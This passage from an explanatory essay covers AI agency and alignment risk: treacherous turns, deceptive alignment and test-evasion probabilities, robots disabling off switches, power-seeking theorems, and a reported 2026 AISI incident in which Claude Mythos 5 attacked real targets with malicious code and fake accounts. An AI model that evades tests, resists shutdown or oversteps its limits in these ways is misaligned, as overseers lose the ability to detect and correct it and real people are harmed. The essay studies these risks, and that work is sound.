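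However, this result does not require a search. A network with the rule "avoid obstacles and keep going right" would do the same, and one with the rule "move towards red" would fail in the maze. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski accepted that a controller without search could be severely misaligned. He thought the difference was that it would not plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still stop it and turns on them when they no longer can.

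A system can plan a treacherous turn only if it can predict how people would react to bad behaviour and behave well because of that prediction. A plant can't do this, however well it grows towards the light. Demski added that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about such claims.

A system that does no search may also behave deceptively. Suppose training penalises a robot for hiding dirt, but only in rooms with a visible supervisor. The robot may learn the rule "scrub when a supervisor is present, otherwise cover the dirt with a sheet". From outside this looks like a betrayal, although the robot has not planned anything. A controller without search can't invent a new deception for a situation unlike any in its training, so finding no search in a system would rule out that route to deceptive behaviour, but not learned rules like the robot's.

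### Why a small error can have extreme results

Hubinger and colleagues worried that an unintended optimiser might take extreme actions, far from what its designers intended, to get a higher score. They were most concerned about systems whose objectives and methods of optimisation apply to the real world, which presumably excludes chess programs.

More searching can make a small error in the objective matter more. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the cleaning robot's possible plans fools the camera completely, and every such plan gets a better reading than any honest one. If the robot compares randomly chosen plans and picks the one with the best reading, the chance that it picks a dishonest plan is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of plans it compares:

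| Plans compared | Chance of picking one that fools the camera |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

A weak version of this robot would look well behaved, and its developers might see no reason not to give it a faster computer. This result depends on dishonest plans getting the best readings. If the best honest plan got an equally good reading, more searching would not favour dishonest ones.

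### Resources and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental goals. They would protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off.

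A small calculation shows how such a goal can arise. A robot's objective is the number of rooms it cleans, and it has time for ten. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off after five. Disabling the switch would take as long as cleaning one room:

- Leaving the switch alone gives an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 rooms.
- Disabling the switch gives 9 rooms.

A robot that compared these options would disable the switch, even though its objective does not include survival. If it had time for only two rooms and the same chance of being switched off halfway, it would clean 1.5 rooms on average by leaving the switch alone and only 1 by disabling it. With that chance, disabling the switch lets the robot clean more rooms on average if it has time for more than four.

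The owner could subtract a penalty of two rooms for touching the switch. This would protect the switch in the ten-room case, since 9 − 2 is less than 7.5. But a fixed penalty works only up to a certain size of task, and the robot would still disable the switch if there were time for more than 12 rooms.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. As a simple example, suppose a system can reach ten lasting outcomes, and being switched off leads to only one of them. If someone assigns scores to the outcomes at random, the switched-off outcome will score highest one time in ten, so the best policy for the other nine-tenths of objectives is to stay on.

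Real objectives do not arise at random, though. Developers could train a system to give a high score to stopping on request, and the theorem does not show that they would fail. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and a trained network may be far from optimal. The theorem gives a reason to expect strong optimisers to resist being switched off by default, but not the probability that any actual system will do so.

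### Whether intelligence implies goals

In one version of the safety argument, a system is supposed to have goals simply because it is intelligent. Inconsistent preferences can make someone lose money. Suppose she would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. After three swaps she has her banana back and has lost three pence. Theorems about rational choice show that, under certain conditions, anyone whose preferences avoid this kind of loss behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A highly intelligent system would avoid such losses, so it might seem bound to be a maximiser, with all of Omohundro's instrumental goals.

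In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) rejected this step. A utility function can assign scores to whole histories of the world, including everything the system does, so any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives that behaviour the highest score. A robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent by this standard, yet it doesn't collect resources or try to stop people from switching it off.

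Shah's argument refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals in the world, but it does not show that intelligent systems will lack such goals. Shah thought there were other reasons to expect goal-directed systems. For example, people want things done and may build systems that pursue goals to do them. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to systems that already have goals for how the world turns out, and we need to investigate whether a particular system has them.

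### Why a good record may not settle the matter

A record of safe behaviour is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that the maze network is heading for doors and a 20% chance that it is heading for red things. The network then reaches the door in 1,000 mazes with red doors. It would have done so under either explanation, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. She would learn more from a single maze with a blue door and a red vase, because the network would head for a different object under each explanation.

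She can design this maze because she has thought of colour. If the doors in training were also always tall, well lit and at the end of a corridor, she would have to separate those features too, and there may be others that never occur to her. The problem is serious but ordinary, because testers can keep varying the conditions, and each variation rules out a possible explanation.

Variation helps much less against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser has learned the base objective but scores well on it only to further a goal of its own. Such a system would also go to the blue door if it expected a test. Suppose it misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test, and that it recognises each test independently with probability *q*. The chance of catching it at least once in *n* tests is then 1 − *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 90%, it takes 29 tests to have a 95%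 chance of catching it, and if *q* is 99%, it takes 299. If all the tests share a feature that gives them away, no number of tests will be enough.

A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning would cast suspicion on every system, since harmless systems also have clean records and the possibility of deception does not make it likely. Any reason to think that training produces deceptive systems often enough to matter has to come from the arguments and experiments about training. But needlessly restricting a harmless tool only wastes some of its usefulness, whereas giving broad access to a capable agent with the wrong goal could do harm that is hard to undo.

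Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a much stronger conclusion about advanced AI. The institute's *The Problem* (2024) reports that they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Reaching that conclusion from the four premises also requires arguing that such systems will be powerful enough to defeat any human response and that developers will not fix the systems' goals in time. One can think that misclassifying an agent would be a serious mistake without accepting either claim.

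### Whether capable AI has to be an agent

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become superhuman in every field without any single system pursuing long-term goals. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. To plan a bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and a third estimate the cost, and people would choose the design. Developing new AI services would itself be a set of such tasks, so even rapid progress in AI would not require an agent in charge of it.

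The off-switch calculation somewhat supports this approach, because the robot had no reason to touch its switch when it had only two rooms to clean. Drexler's proposal also makes it less important to classify each system correctly, because misclassifying a service that runs briefly and can only return a number is less dangerous than misclassifying a system with broad access to the internet.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that economic pressure would favour agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice, decide and act, so a competitor who lets the system act will be faster. Services can also form an agent when somebody connects them, as the text predictor and the program around it did in the paperclip story.

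Drexler argued that agents are unnecessary, and this may still be true. But leading laboratories now train general models to act over long periods with tools, and sell them as agents. These products clearly pursue goals, but it is still uncertain which goals they have besides the ones in their instructions. Whether a system is an agent at all now matters mostly for systems presented as non-agents.

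Proposed US laws mostly define dangerous AI by its abilities rather than by whether it is an agent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include being able to automate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving people, modifying its own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. None of these traits is agency as such, though Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An earlier Senate bill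 came closer to agency, since its definition of superintelligence, as summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, includes operating autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well leading models can carry out cyberattacks. In one exercise, it asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do.

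On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, did this in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That leaves one case among the 79 runs of other models.

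In the worst incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target relies on. AISI (2026) reported that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

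The incident is good evidence that a system can be competent in ways its testers did not plan for. The exercise was about a simulated network, but Mythos 5 found a possible route to the flag through a real person. The incident also shows instrumental behaviour, since a fake account is useful in such an exercise only as a means to something else. This behaviour is narrower than what Omohundro predicted, because the accounts served one task, and neither they nor the malicious code show an attempt to gather resources for general use or avoid being switched off.

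It is harder to say whether the model had the wrong objective. It may have learned the wrong one, as with the red doors. If every flag in training was inside a closed simulation, "get the flag" and "get the flag without involving real people" would have earned the same reward. This would explain the behaviour, but nobody has shown that it happened. The model may instead have had an acceptable objective and a false belief, like the woman who presses a button because she thinks it creates paintings.

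*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by running simulated copies of the exercise. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and it gave invalid justifications. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, if the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A false belief that its targets were simulated is therefore unlikely to fully explain the attacks.

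A test with only such questions would have given a misleadingly good result. This supports the premise that a test can fail to show how a system will act, although here the exercise showed it as soon as someone ran it. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it may be in a simulation. Otherwise, testers could dismiss any attack because the model had written that nothing was real.

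AISI had deliberately set up Mythos 5 as an agent and given it a goal, so the incident has no bearing on whether people might mistake an agent for a tool. The testers did not know how Mythos 5 would treat limits that the goal left out. The incident also does not show whether Mythos 5 is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the same actions could come from a search over possible attacks or from habits learned in earlier hacking tasks.

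### Deciding what to audit

A working test for agency would help developers and regulators choose which systems to examine closely. A thorough audit takes expert time, and most programs that contain a neural network do not need one. The test could be useful for this even if it made many mistakes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 trained systems, of which 20 are agents that nobody has recognised. A test correctly flags 90% of agents but also flags 10% of the others:

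| Result | Agents | Non-agents | Share that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |

Most of the flagged systems are false alarms, so a flag should lead to an audit rather than a ban. But auditors now have 116 systems to examine instead of 1,000, and these include 18 of the 20 agents. The two agents that the test missed are a greater concern. If they had learned to avoid looking like agents, they may be the ones that most needed an audit.

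Connecting a model to other software can make it part of an agent, so developers would need to test whether the combined system is an agent, and repeat the test after major changes. They could skip the test for known agents and go straight to the more difficult audit of the agents' goals.

### Checking a design that is meant to have no goals

Some researchers want to build very capable systems that are not agents. The best-known proposal is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

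The design's two main parts are a world model that produces theories to explain what people have observed and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to express uncertainty, so the system would give a probability instead of committing to one theory that might be wrong. It is designed to explain the world, not to change it or please anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggested using it for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block it if the probability was too high.

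A guardrail with goals of its own would be worse than none, because people would trust it to judge everything else. Developers who set out to build a non-agent may not get one, since training might produce an optimiser that nobody planned. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its answers.

Rewarding accurate answers does not fully remove the problem. Suppose people trust a system's forecasts about a bank. If it announces a 5% chance that the bank will fail, customers leave their money where it is, and banks in this position do fail 5% of the time. If it announces 95%, customers panic and the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate. They even have the same expected score under the logarithmic rule that trainers commonly use for probabilities:

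0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 = −0.20

Accuracy therefore does not favour the harmless forecast. If the system had even a slight goal of its own, that goal could determine which forecast it gives. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The operators would then have to check that it answers this question and not the original one.

The operators could check with a test based on Kenton and colleagues' causal test. They would ask the system for the chance of rain tomorrow, which its forecast cannot affect, and vary what it expects to follow from its answer. In some trials, a forecast of rain has no consequences. In others, the operators respond to it by giving the system more computing power. A system that only predicts will give 30% in both cases if the evidence supports that. A system that gives 30% in the first case and 60% in the second is adapting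 its answer to the consequences.

Unlike a search for planning in the weights, this check doesn't require anyone to understand the network's algorithm. But it can detect an interest only in consequences that the operators have thought to offer. A system that cared about something else would give 30% every time, and so would one that recognised the trial and expected to lose its position if it failed the trial.
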